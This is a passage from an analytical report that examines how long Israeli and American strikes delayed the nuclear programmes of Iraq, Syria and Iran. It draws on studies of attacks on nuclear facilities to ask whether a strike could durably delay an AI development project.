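Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. This meant that while Iraq worked elsewhere, inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories and to fit walls that would blow away in an explosion, leaving a frame they could quickly rebuild around.

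France declined to replace the reactor, although Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay. Iraq's scientists turned to uranium and tried several enrichment methods at once. The Duelfer Report (2004), an American investigation of Iraq's weapons programmes, attributes this change to the raid and to Iraq's failure to rebuild the reactor (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005). Iraq mined uranium ore and bought more from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. It also obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany and an electromagnetic separation facility that a Yugoslav company built.

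In 1985 Iraq also began Project 182, a plan to build its own plutonium reactor in secret. Iraq intended to reuse heat exchangers, pumps and generators from the wreck of Osirak, but the project never got beyond theoretical studies. The design required heavy water, and Iraq had done little more than read about how to make it. At least one account says Iraq essentially abandoned the project in 1988, when its enrichment program needed the resources.

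### How near Iraq was by 1991

More people and money did not quickly produce a bomb. Fields describes fitful progress until 1987, with organisational and scientific problems. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for 1,000. Jafar estimated that year that the centrifuges would be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough material for one bomb and could make another 10 kilograms of enriched uranium a year. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, later estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997.

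Other estimates are shorter. Betts judges that Iraq was very close to a weapon in 1990, and that Saddam might have had one if he had waited another year before invading Kuwait. The difference may partly reflect a shortcut that Iraq attempted after the invasion. Its scientists prepared to extract highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied, including the French fuel that had survived the 1981 raid. War interrupted the work before they had a weapon.

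Iraq's scientists hadn't finished designing the weapon either. According to Reiter, they had not completely worked out how to make the explosive lenses, the neutron initiator and the uranium parts, or how to make the weapon small enough for an aircraft or missile. Iraq might have tested a crude device sooner than it could have delivered a usable weapon. Estimates of how close Iraq was to a bomb differ partly because "a bomb" can mean either one.

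### Whether the raid delayed Iraq

Israel claimed that the raid had set Iraq back by at least ten years. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that it might have been 15, and Bill Clinton credited the raid with keeping Saddam from developing nuclear power. Betts finds no evidence of any delay and thinks the attack may have sped Iraq up. Reiter reaches a similar conclusion. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced that programme onto a harder and slower technical route.

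Tamsett makes the most detailed case for a long delay. Losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it ran into serious supply, scientific and engineering problems. Without the raid, Iraq could have spent the same money on secret plutonium reactors. The attack also drew attention to Iraq and made foreign suppliers more careful. Tamsett takes Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 as proof that the raid worked.

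That last inference doesn't follow. Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991, after the raid, doesn't show when it would have built one if the raid hadn't happened.

The table compares five assumptions about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. It uses 1994, the later of Jafar's dates, for Iraq's first nuclear bomb after the raid, and it leaves out the effect of the 1991 war. The other dates are rough calculations, not historical estimates.

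| What Iraq would have done without the raid | First bomb without the raid | Delay caused by the raid |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly made plutonium at Osirak from 1982 and built a weapon within three years | 1985 | 9 years |
| Made the plutonium, but been held up by the design problems that remained in 1991 | 1992 or later | 2 years at most |
| Waited for the French to leave at the end of 1989, then made 2 kg of plutonium a year | 1992 | 2 years |
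| Begun secret enrichment in 1985 instead of 1981, at the same pace | 1998 | −4 years |
| Never begun a secret programme | Never | None; the raid created the danger |

The first row gives nearly the delay that Israel claimed. That figure assumes high plutonium output, a diversion that neither the French nor the IAEA stopped, and much faster work on the weapon than Iraq managed. Tamsett's supporters could reply that weapon design would have gone faster if enrichment hadn't absorbed so many scientists. But Iraq had only about 400 scientists before the raid, and it may never have hired the other 6,600 if Israel hadn't attacked.

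The record contains little evidence of the secret reactors Tamsett describes. Project 182 began after France had refused to rebuild Osirak, and it relied on parts from the wreck. Reiter doubts that Iraq would have started such a project much earlier if Osirak had still been standing. He also cites equipment Iraq bought abroad in the 1980s, including a Japanese high-speed camera and German centrifuge technology, as evidence that suppliers had not become careful enough to make a difference.

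The last row is doubtful too. In private meetings between 1978 and 1981, Saddam repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel, according to the Arms Control Association. Iraq was also at war with Iran. Saddam would probably have ordered a serious programme eventually, even though Braut-Hegghammer found Iraq's efforts before the raid "directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields). Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist, reported that Saddam had already given such an order in December 1979, but Albright, who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to believe that Hamza had exaggerated his experiences.

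Braut-Hegghammer's two effects work in opposite directions, so the raid could have delayed or accelerated Iraq's first bomb, depending on the size of each effect. If the harder route took three years longer, but the raid made Iraq start five years earlier, the bomb would have come two years sooner. If the route took eight years longer and Iraq started only two years earlier, the bomb would have come six years later.

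How much the loss of the Osirak reactor delayed Iraq's weapons programme depends on whether Iraq could have used the reactor for weapons. If safeguards would have prevented that, losing the reactor delayed the programme little, because Iraq would have needed secret facilities anyway. The safeguards look strong enough that a delay of a decade is unlikely. The strike could plausibly have delayed the programme by a year or two or accelerated it by several years, and the evidence isn't enough to tell which happened.

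Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, accepts that the raid only set the programme back, but argues that this was enough because the 1991 war came before Iraq had a weapon. Even a short delay can decide the outcome if something else then ends the project. Israel could not have known in 1981, though, that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later. Pollack also assumes that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1991 without the raid, which only the first row of the table supports.

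### How the Iraqi programme ended

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and bombed every nuclear site it knew about. Betts recounts that inspectors who entered Iraq afterwards found a huge weapons infrastructure that Western intelligence had missed. Iraq would have kept much of it if the coalition had relied on bombing alone.

The UN Security Council required Iraq, as a condition of the ceasefire, to give up its nuclear weapons work and the material for it. Inspectors demolished buildings and destroyed equipment, and by early 1994 they had removed the last of the highly enriched uranium from the country. Economic sanctions, in force since the invasion of Kuwait, restricted what Iraq could import and how much oil it could sell. The inspectors left in late 1998 and didn't return until 2002, but the sanctions continued until after the American invasion of 2003.

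The Duelfer Report concluded that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq made no concerted effort to restart it afterwards. Many of the scientists were still in Iraq, but their ability to resume the work had decayed. When Iraq lost a reactor in 1981, it responded by hiring thousands of people. After 1991 it had more knowledge than in 1981, but it lacked the material, the equipment and the freedom to buy more.

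### The reactor at Al Kibar

On 6 September 2007 Israeli jets destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in the eastern Syrian province of Deir al-Zor. Israel didn't admit to the raid until 2018, and Bashar al-Assad's government insisted that the site was an ordinary military base. According to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026), American intelligence concluded that the building was a reactor and that North Korea had helped to build it.

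Al Kibar was much better suited to weapons than Osirak. It was a gas-cooled graphite reactor, the type France had refused to sell to Iraq, and it closely followed the design of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật*, a Vietnamese news article, notes that the reactor had no turbine or generator and was to release its heat into the Euphrates. This type of reactor runs on natural uranium, so Syria didn't need to enrich its fuel or buy enriched fuel from a supplier like France. No technicians from a wary foreign government were there to report on it, and no inspectors knew it existed.

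After the raid, Syria cleared the site and obstructed the IAEA's investigation. In 2011 the agency judged that the building was "very likely" to have been a reactor, and its board found that Syria had breached its obligations. Syria let inspectors take samples at three related locations in 2024, before Assad fell that December. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that samples from one location contained particles of processed uranium.

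Syria's new government gave the IAEA unrestricted access in 2025. In July 2026 it told the agency about an undeclared store, and inspectors visited the following month. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said they had to break through walls and squeeze along narrow passages to reach the material, according to Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*. The store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes already in fuel rods, according to Al-Monitor (2026). ABC Color's *El OIEA encuentra "varias toneladas" de uranio natural* (2026) reports that at another site Grossi's team also saw large quantities of graphite linked to the reactor.

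The IAEA has now confirmed that Al Kibar was a reactor under construction and that a plant in Syria made its fuel. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at producing material for weapons, but said that nobody could judge the former government's intentions. According to *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026), he also thought it very possible that the Syrians had set off explosions at the site to hinder an investigation. If they did, Syria itself destroyed part of what the bombs had left.

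In September 2026 the IAEA's board closed its file on Syria, but some important questions remain open. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, says the new findings don't show the full extent of the reactor and reprocessing project or of North Korea's role. Britain has asked where the material came from in its statement *Syria* (Farrey, 2026).

### Why Syria apparently never rebuilt

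The finds make it harder to argue that Syria lacked the materials. A reactor like Yongbyon's holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so the surviving rods may have been enough for a first load of fuel. Syria also had graphite and people who had worked in a fuel plant. Several research and storage sites also survived the raid but were mostly inactive, according to Newsbomb's *Site 99*, a Greek article based on Axios reporting.

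Dependence on North Korea is a better explanation. Making fuel rods for a reactor doesn't teach engineers to design and build one, and Syria had no known experience of doing so alone. North Korea might have helped again, though. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *시리아, 북한 도움으로 만든 핵물질 '더티밤 원료' 내준다…"미·IAEA 합의*, a Korean newspaper article, relays a suspicion that North Korea tried to sell Syria graphite rods in 2012. If so, North Korea was still willing to trade five years after the raid, but it would have had to deliver large amounts of equipment while several intelligence services were looking for it.

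Exposure probably mattered more. The United States publicly accused Syria in April 2008, less than a year after the raid. Israel had shown that it could find and destroy a reactor, and a second one would have been just as large and hot. Syria also denied that the first reactor had existed, and building another would have undermined that denial. Iraq could avoid this problem by switching to enrichment, which is easier to hide. Syria had no known enrichment programme and much less money than Iraq to create one.

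Civil war is a good explanation only for the later years. The fighting began in 2011, and Islamic State overran much of Deir al-Zor province in 2014, so building a new reactor there would have been almost impossible. But Syria had already gone about three and a half years before the war without any known rebuilding. Exposure, the need for foreign help and the lack of an alternative best explain that period, although no Syrian document or official has publicly confirmed the reasons.

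Syria may also have done some work that nobody has found. The fuel store remained undeclared for nearly 19 years after the raid, so a small research project could have stayed hidden too. A complete second reactor is much less likely, since inspectors have had unrestricted access since 2025 and have reported none.

If Syria would otherwise have started the reactor in 2008, the raid had delayed it by about 16 years when Assad fell in 2024. The delay to a bomb is much less certain, because nobody has publicly identified a Syrian reprocessing plant. Without one, and without help from abroad, Syria might have run the reactor for several years and still had no separated plutonium when the civil war began. In that case, the war might have prevented a bomb even without the raid.

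| | Iraq after 1981 | Syria after 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| What the raid destroyed | An unfinished research reactor under foreign supervision | A nearly finished secret reactor suited to making plutonium |
| What survived | About 12 kg of highly enriched French fuel, some reactor parts | 73 tonnes of uranium metal, mostly in fuel rods; graphite |
| Who could replace the reactor | France, which declined; Iraq's own attempt stayed on paper | Probably only North Korea |
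| What knowledge remained | About 400 scientists, led from late 1981 by Jafar | Fuel production; little known ability to build a reactor alone |
| What the state did | Greatly enlarged the programme, hid it and changed to enrichment | Denied everything, cleared the site and hid the material |
| Delay claimed | 10–15 years by Israeli leaders; none, or an acceleration, by Reiter and Betts | No agreed figure; no known reactor in the 17 years until Assad fell |

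## Testing the estimate against Iran

Israel destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors before either had started operating. Iran's nuclear programme was much further along when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. Its plants had been enriching uranium for years, and most of the enriched uranium probably survived the bombing.

Nearly a year and a half later, inspectors have reported no repairs at the damaged sites. This doesn't show that the officials who forecast a long delay were right, because Iran may not have tried to rebuild, and nobody outside the country can check what it is doing elsewhere.

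### What Iran had in June 2025

Iran had 126 cascades, groups of centrifuges that pass uranium gas from one machine to the next. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* says 102 of them were in an underground hall at Natanz, where the working ones enriched uranium to about 5%. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* says a cascade has 160 to 180 centrifuges, so Iran had installed between 20,000 and 23,000 machines.

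Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, had only 16 cascades, an eighth of the total. But in the last quarter on record before the strikes, it produced 166 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, the closest Iran had to weapons grade. That was nine-tenths of Iran's output at that level, and a pilot plant above ground at Natanz produced the other 19 kilograms.

A complex at Isfahan turned uranium into the gas that centrifuges need. It also had an unused production line for uranium metal, which a bomb requires, and a network of tunnels for storage. Separate workshops made centrifuge parts. Inspectors had not entered those workshops since February 2021, and Iran could have made more centrifuges than it installed.

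The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

A rough calculation shows why this stock matters so much. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Suppose a bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Making this from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Making it from 44 kilograms of uranium already at 60% takes only about 56 units if the waste contains 20%. The plants have by then done almost 99% of the work. One cascade of 170 advanced centrifuges, each doing about five units a year, could finish the job in 24 days, but would need more than five and a half years if it started from natural uranium.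 (These times ignore losses and the work of setting up the cascade.)

Iran's stock of enriched uranium is comparable to a checkpoint from late in a training run. A state that keeps either one can finish its project with far fewer machines than it needed to get that far.

### What the strikes destroyed

Israel began its attack on 13 June 2025. It destroyed the pilot plant and main power supply at Natanz and hit the buildings for making uranium gas and metal at Isfahan. On 21 June the United States dropped 12 of its largest bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan.

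*Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that officials quoted by CNN in the following days thought the centrifuges were largely intact. Grossi, the IAEA's head, thought vibration had probably wrecked those at Fordow even if no bomb had reached the hall. Later evidence supports Grossi's view. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso) compares satellite images of Natanz with older ones from its construction and finds that the bombs had probably gone straight into the enrichment hall. It also reports that workshops for making centrifuges were destroyed.

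The enriched uranium was harder to reach. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, reportedly told senators the storage areas at Isfahan were too deep for any American bomb to reach. The missiles fired at Isfahan seem to have been meant to block the tunnel entrances. Vice-President JD Vance said the aim was to bury the material. Iran had also told the IAEA that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, which it kept in small canisters that are fairly easy to move.

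The war that began on 28 February 2026 did less damage to the nuclear programme. The IAEA confirmed new damage at Natanz in early March, according to Israel National News, and Israel bombed a uranium-processing plant later that month. But American attacks concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leaders and arms industry. *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, a May 2026 Reuters report carried by Ynet, cites three unnamed sources as saying that American intelligence agencies still thought Iran needed up to about a year to build a weapon, as they had the previous summer.

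Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, was not surprised, because recent American strikes had not prioritised nuclear targets. As far as he knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in places American bombs can't reach. Other analysts suggested that the 2025 strikes had left few major targets that could be destroyed easily and safely. The White House argued that the war had removed the conventional forces that shielded the programme. That could make it easier to stop Iran in future, but it doesn't change how long Iran would need to build a bomb if left undisturbed.

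### Months, a year or many years

| Date | Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked | Set back a few months | The programme, without a stated milestone |
| June 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | Years | Rebuilding Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
| 25 June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Set back many years | The ability to make nuclear weapons |
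| 29 June 2025 | Grossi | A matter of months | Resuming some enrichment |
| 2 July 2025 | Pentagon | Set back one to two years | The programme, without a stated milestone |
| July 2025 | James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, arms control experts | About a year | Building one weapon |
| Summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | US intelligence agencies, via Reuters | Nine months to a year, up from three to six months | Building one weapon after deciding to |

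CSIS adds that John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, reportedly shared the Israeli view.

Several of these estimates can be true at once because they cover different amounts of rebuilding. Grossi spoke of Iran getting "a few cascades" running, a tiny fraction of the 126 it had before, while Gabbard was describing three large industrial sites. Iran could restore a few cascades within months, use them to finish the material for a bomb within a year, and still need many years to restore everything else.

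Some of the figures give the total time to a weapon, while others give only the time the strikes added. Before June 2025, the agencies thought Iran could build a bomb three to six months after deciding to. After the strikes, they thought it would take nine to twelve months. The widely reported "year" is therefore the total time, and the delay is about six months.

This may also explain why accounts of the leaked assessment differ. CNN's source said the estimated setback was "maybe a few months", but CSIS says the assessment suggested Iran could have a weapon in nine months. If Iran was three to six months away from a weapon before the strikes, a setback of a few months would leave it roughly nine months away. The assessment that Trump rejected would then be close to what the agencies later concluded.

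The delay to a bomb can also be shorter than the delay to one of the steps in making it. Suppose that building the explosive device takes five months, preparing the uranium takes one, and Iran does both at the same time. It has a bomb after five months. If the strikes raise the time needed to prepare the uranium to ten months, the bomb takes ten months. The uranium is delayed by nine months but the bomb by only five, because without the strikes the uranium would have been ready four months before the device.

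Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that the condition of the uranium stock hardly mattered, because Iran could not make a bomb without the uranium metal plant at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association thinks he overstated the plant's importance. Iran had made small amounts of the metal in a laboratory and might already own the equipment to do so again. The IAEA estimates that converting the uranium to metal would take one to three weeks in a working facility. Losing the plant would lengthen the delay only if replacing it took longer than the rest of the work needed to make a bomb.

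Richard Nephew, a former American envoy for Iran, argues in The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Reconstitution Options* that the estimates differ mainly because people mean different things by reconstitution. He lists four options for Iran: settling for foreign-built power reactors, rebuilding its old programme under inspection, rebuilding it without inspection, or replacing it with a small secret weapons programme. The small programme would need less material and space, and Iran could bury it more deeply.

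Nephew also thinks that Iran could probably make a few crude weapons without rebuilding much. It might use the 60% uranium without enriching it further, which the Arms Control Association considers possible but unlikely. In that case, the loss of the enrichment plants would hardly delay Iran's first bomb.

Israel's estimate of "many years" contradicts both the American agencies and Acton and Lewis if it refers to a single crude weapon. CSIS takes Israel's view seriously because Israel had penetrated Iranian institutions so thoroughly. But Israel had just fought a war to set the programme back, and its commission did not specify which milestone would be delayed. The American estimate deserves more weight for a first bomb because it has a defined milestone and several agencies broadly agree on it.

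### What the killed scientists knew

Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists during the twelve-day war in June 2025. Some had worked on the secret weapons programme that, according to the IAEA and American intelligence, Iran halted in 2003. One of the dead was Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who had survived an assassination attempt in 2010.

David Albright argues that the killings have made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. He told Reuters that bombs can destroy practical know-how, even though they can't erase knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi make a similar argument about tacit knowledge. Iran is not known to have practised weapons design on any scale for over twenty years, so the people who had done it before would have been valuable, and there may have been few of them.

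The loss probably matters less for enrichment. Iran ran thousands of centrifuges until June 2025, so it had a large staff with recent experience, and 14 deaths could remove only a small part of that staff. CSIS expects Iran could replace its lost experts over time, but adds that fear of assassination might keep others from working openly, and that Iran would struggle to recruit for a secret project knowing that Israel had informers inside the state.

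Nobody has published a figure for the delay that the killings caused. Estimating it would require knowing how many experienced weapons designers Iran still has and how well the dead had trained their colleagues. According to the Reuters report, the deaths might make the setback longer than the agencies estimated.

Poorer know-how could also make Iran use more material instead of more time. If the chance of a first device working fell from 80% to 50%, Iran would need two attempts on average instead of 1.25. With enough uranium for ten weapons, it could try again after a failure, although a failed test might reveal the project.

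### What Iran has repaired, and where

On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had not identified "any activity to repair or reconstruct" the facilities damaged in 2025 and 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). Gabbard had earlier told Congress in written testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026).

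Satellite images from the autumn of 2025 show that Iran had filled in and capped the hole the bombs made at Natanz, but had not repaired the electricity supply. It had scattered at least 19 industrial chillers around the site, probably to protect them from another attack. At Fordow, the tunnel entrances were still full of earth. The plant that made uranium gas for the centrifuges was in ruins, as was a centrifuge factory at Karaj.

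Elsewhere, Albright and colleagues found that workers had reopened one of the tunnels at Isfahan and put thick barriers in front of it, apparently to stop cruise missiles. Construction continued at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Iran had announced it as a centrifuge assembly plant, and the attackers had not visibly hit it in June. Crews were cleaning up three bombed sites linked to weapons research, and may have been salvaging equipment or removing evidence.

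Albright and colleagues also describe two earlier cases in which Iran recovered quickly. An attack in the autumn of 2024 destroyed Taleghan 2, a building they link to nuclear weapons work, and its replacement was nearly complete about a year later. After a drone attack on the Karaj factory in June 2021, Iran had moved production of centrifuge parts to Isfahan by the following January, and it later repaired the original factory. Iran can therefore replace a building in about a year and move a workshop in about seven months. Both jobs were much smaller than restoring an underground hall with more than 16,000 centrifuges.

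The record since June 2025 doesn't show which forecast was right. Grossi, Acton and Lewis said what Iran could do if it tried. If it has not tried, either the forecast of a few months or a forecast of several years may have been right. When a destroyed site works again depends on when rebuilding starts as well as how long it takes. If Iran began rebuilding at Natanz in January 2027 and needed two years, the plant would return three and a half years after the strikes, even though an analyst who had estimated two years for the work would have been correct.

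Breakout time is counted from when a country starts on a bomb, so it does not shrink just because time passes. If Iran had started in July 2025, the American estimate implies that it would have had a bomb by about the middle of 2026. In May 2026 the agencies still thought it needed up to a year, so they apparently believed that Iran had neither started on a bomb nor shortened the path to one in the meantime.

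### Why the plants are still in ruins

Fear of another attack is probably the most important reason. The United States has struck Iran several times since the truce of April 2026. RFE/RL's *Hours After Trump Warning, US Resumes Air Strikes On Iran* describes two nights of bombing in June, and Arab News' *US military completes latest strikes against Iran* (2026) reports more strikes at the start of September. On 17 November American aircraft hit a missile site on Qeshm Island, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Later that month Trump said the United States had seen no serious activity at Pickaxe Mountain but would bomb it if fighting resumed, according to UNN's *Trump named the Iranian nuclear facility that the United States will strike* (2026). Iran has also lost much of its air defence, and a new plant at Natanz would be a large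 investment in a place that two enemies know how to hit.

Fear alone doesn't fully explain why Iran repaired almost nothing at its enrichment plants during the eight months or so without major strikes between the two wars. Iran may also have lacked the means. Albright and colleagues point out that rebuilding would require many imported goods that sanctions forbid, and that the UN restored its own sanctions in 2025. The gas plant at Isfahan depended heavily on such imports. Iran had also lost its known centrifuge factories, which it would have had to replace before it could make new centrifuges. Grossi said in November 2025 that Iran had the knowledge and material for a few weapons but would need time to rebuild its industrial base, according to Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025).

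But a general shortage of money or workers is a weak explanation, because Iran found both to build tunnels, walls and missile barriers. Shortages probably limited Iran's ability to equip buildings more than its ability to construct them.

Iran may also have chosen to wait. It has said publicly that it will rebuild, but it could put off the expense until a peace agreement settles which plants it may keep. And if it wanted only the option of building a few weapons, its stock of uranium enriched to 60% would be far more useful than a rebuilt Natanz. It would then make sense to guard the tunnels and leave the plants in ruins.

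Finally, Iran may be rebuilding in secret. It would not need much space, because a few cascades could quickly enrich its 60% uranium to weapons grade. It may still have centrifuges that inspectors never counted. Satellite images show vehicles and earthworks but not activity under a mountain. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, which might have been anything from maintenance to work on a new plant.

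A secret replacement for the whole programme is much less likely. In late 2025, Albright and colleagues thought Iran could not make centrifuges or enrich uranium on a significant scale. Bringing in equipment for tens of thousands of centrifuges would leave many traces, and Israeli intelligence had shown it could find much smaller secrets.

The location of the work helps to separate these explanations. Through late 2025, Iran left exposed plants alone and continued to dig and fortify underground. It would have had little reason to put missile barriers in front of a tunnel if it had simply lost interest. If the only problem was a lack of centrifuges, Iran might still have repaired power lines and ventilation while it waited for them. The pattern fits a country that expected more bombs and cared most about protecting what it still had. Inspectors have not been able to check whether Iran has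 also enriched uranium at the underground sites, because Iran has kept them out.

### Estimating without inspectors

Before the strikes, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). If Iran had begun enriching uranium to weapons grade at Natanz or Fordow, inspectors would have noticed quickly. The inspectors left at the end of the June war, and Iran then passed a law that made their return depend on guarantees for its facilities and scientists.

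Some inspections resumed for a time. The IAEA (2025) told its board in November that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites. Those visits had lapsed by June 2026. DiCarlo (2026), in *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*, cites a UN report from that month in which the agency recorded no field inspections under its main agreement with Iran. Inspectors went to the Bushehr power station in September but have not returned to the bombed plants.

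As a result, the IAEA can't say where the 440.9 kilograms of 60% uranium are, or confirm the location of about 8.6 tonnes of less enriched material. In its report of 13 November 2026, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of this material from peaceful uses, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Grossi had said in June that most people's impression was that the 60% uranium had not moved.

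The same report said the agency was "increasingly concerned" about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnels, but the IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). An empty or collapsed hall would not shorten Iran's path to a bomb, but if the plant holds even one working cascade close to the stored uranium, Iran could have enough weapons-grade material within weeks.

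The American estimate of nine months to a year therefore rests on assumptions that nobody can now check. In the worst case described by the Arms Control Association, Iran has already moved some of its 60% enriched uranium to a small secret plant, and needs weeks to enrich it further and months to build the device. The true figure could also be more than a year if the tunnels have collapsed on the uranium, few centrifuges survive, and the dead scientists were hard to replace.

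Losing the inspectors can also cancel part of what an attacker gains. Other states' warning time is the time Iran needs to build a bomb minus the time they take to notice that it has started. Suppose that before the strikes Iran needed five months and inspectors would have noticed within a week, leaving other states nearly five months to react. If Iran now needs eleven months but other states notice only after eight, they have three months to react. The strikes would have delayed the bomb by six months but shortened the warning by almost two. An AI project would similarly be harder to follow if it moved from one well-known campus to rented chips in a dozen places.

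Inspectors might not regain their earlier certainty even if they returned. They would have to work out which centrifuges the bombs had destroyed and which Iran had removed, and some of the evidence lies under rubble.

Inspectors do not look close to returning. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in mid-November that they would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confused cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid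 continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Iran also worries that information it gives inspectors could reach the countries that bombed its sites. That worry grew in November, when the American military offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme.

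## Judging whether the delay would last

Iran's enrichment plants were still in ruins nearly a year and a half after the strikes of June 2025, whereas Iraq responded to the loss of one reactor by expanding its programme more than tenfold. Several scholars have compared attacks on nuclear programmes to find out why only some states recover. Their findings are useful for judging whether a delay to an AI project would last, although some of the conditions that held nuclear programmes back would be much harder to create for AI.

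### Sixteen attacks on nuclear programmes

The main comparison is *Attacking the Atom* (2011), in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks by states on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, all meant to delay a bomb. They found that peacetime raids delayed the target's programme modestly. Wartime raids achieved less, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were.

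Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes many attacks on nuclear programmes. During the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which Germany's nuclear programme seemed to depend on. British commandos failed in 1942, and a bombing raid in November 1943 set back production by a few months. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water and equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them. In the 1980s, Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian nuclear power station at Bushehr.

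Several of the sixteen attacks hit the same place, so they provide less evidence than sixteen independent cases would. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. The finding that peacetime raids caused delay therefore rests on two cases, and scholars still dispute whether the raid on Iraq caused any.

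Attackers also choose targets they expect to destroy. Iraq and Syria, which were bombed, each had one main site. The United States decided against bombing Chinese facilities in the 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994, partly because of the likely military consequences, and strikes on China or North Korea might have worked less well. In Fuhrmann's account, the only attack on a nuclear-armed state was in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, both have nuclear weapons.

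Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the successful attackers had struck well before a nuclear threat was imminent. Braut-Hegghammer suggests a reason in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). A state at an early stage of its nuclear program may decide that rebuilding costs too much or struggle to find suppliers. A state that already makes its own nuclear material can rebuild faster, and many of its officials have a stake in rebuilding. She thinks an attack on such a state could even speed up its work on a bomb.

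The leading AI developers resemble the advanced nuclear states because they have experienced staff, established suppliers and paying customers. A small state with a few thousand imported chips is closer to Syria. But being able to rebuild isn't enough. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected Iran to have the skilled people to replace destroyed facilities fairly quickly, yet inspectors have still seen no repairs at the damaged sites. What a state does after an attack also depends on what it can obtain, how much it wants to reach its goal, whether it can hide the work, and whether anyone stays to prevent rebuilding.

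### Whether the project can replace what it lost

A strike can frighten off suppliers. Fuhrmann and Kreps describe how some attacks "stigmatized" a nuclear programme, as when France stopped helping Iraq after 1981. But a state can find a new supplier if it has enough time. Russia agreed in 1995 to finish the power station at Bushehr, which West German companies had begun, and it started supplying electricity in 2011. (Iran's 1979 revolution had already halted construction, so the Iraqi raids explain only part of the delay.)

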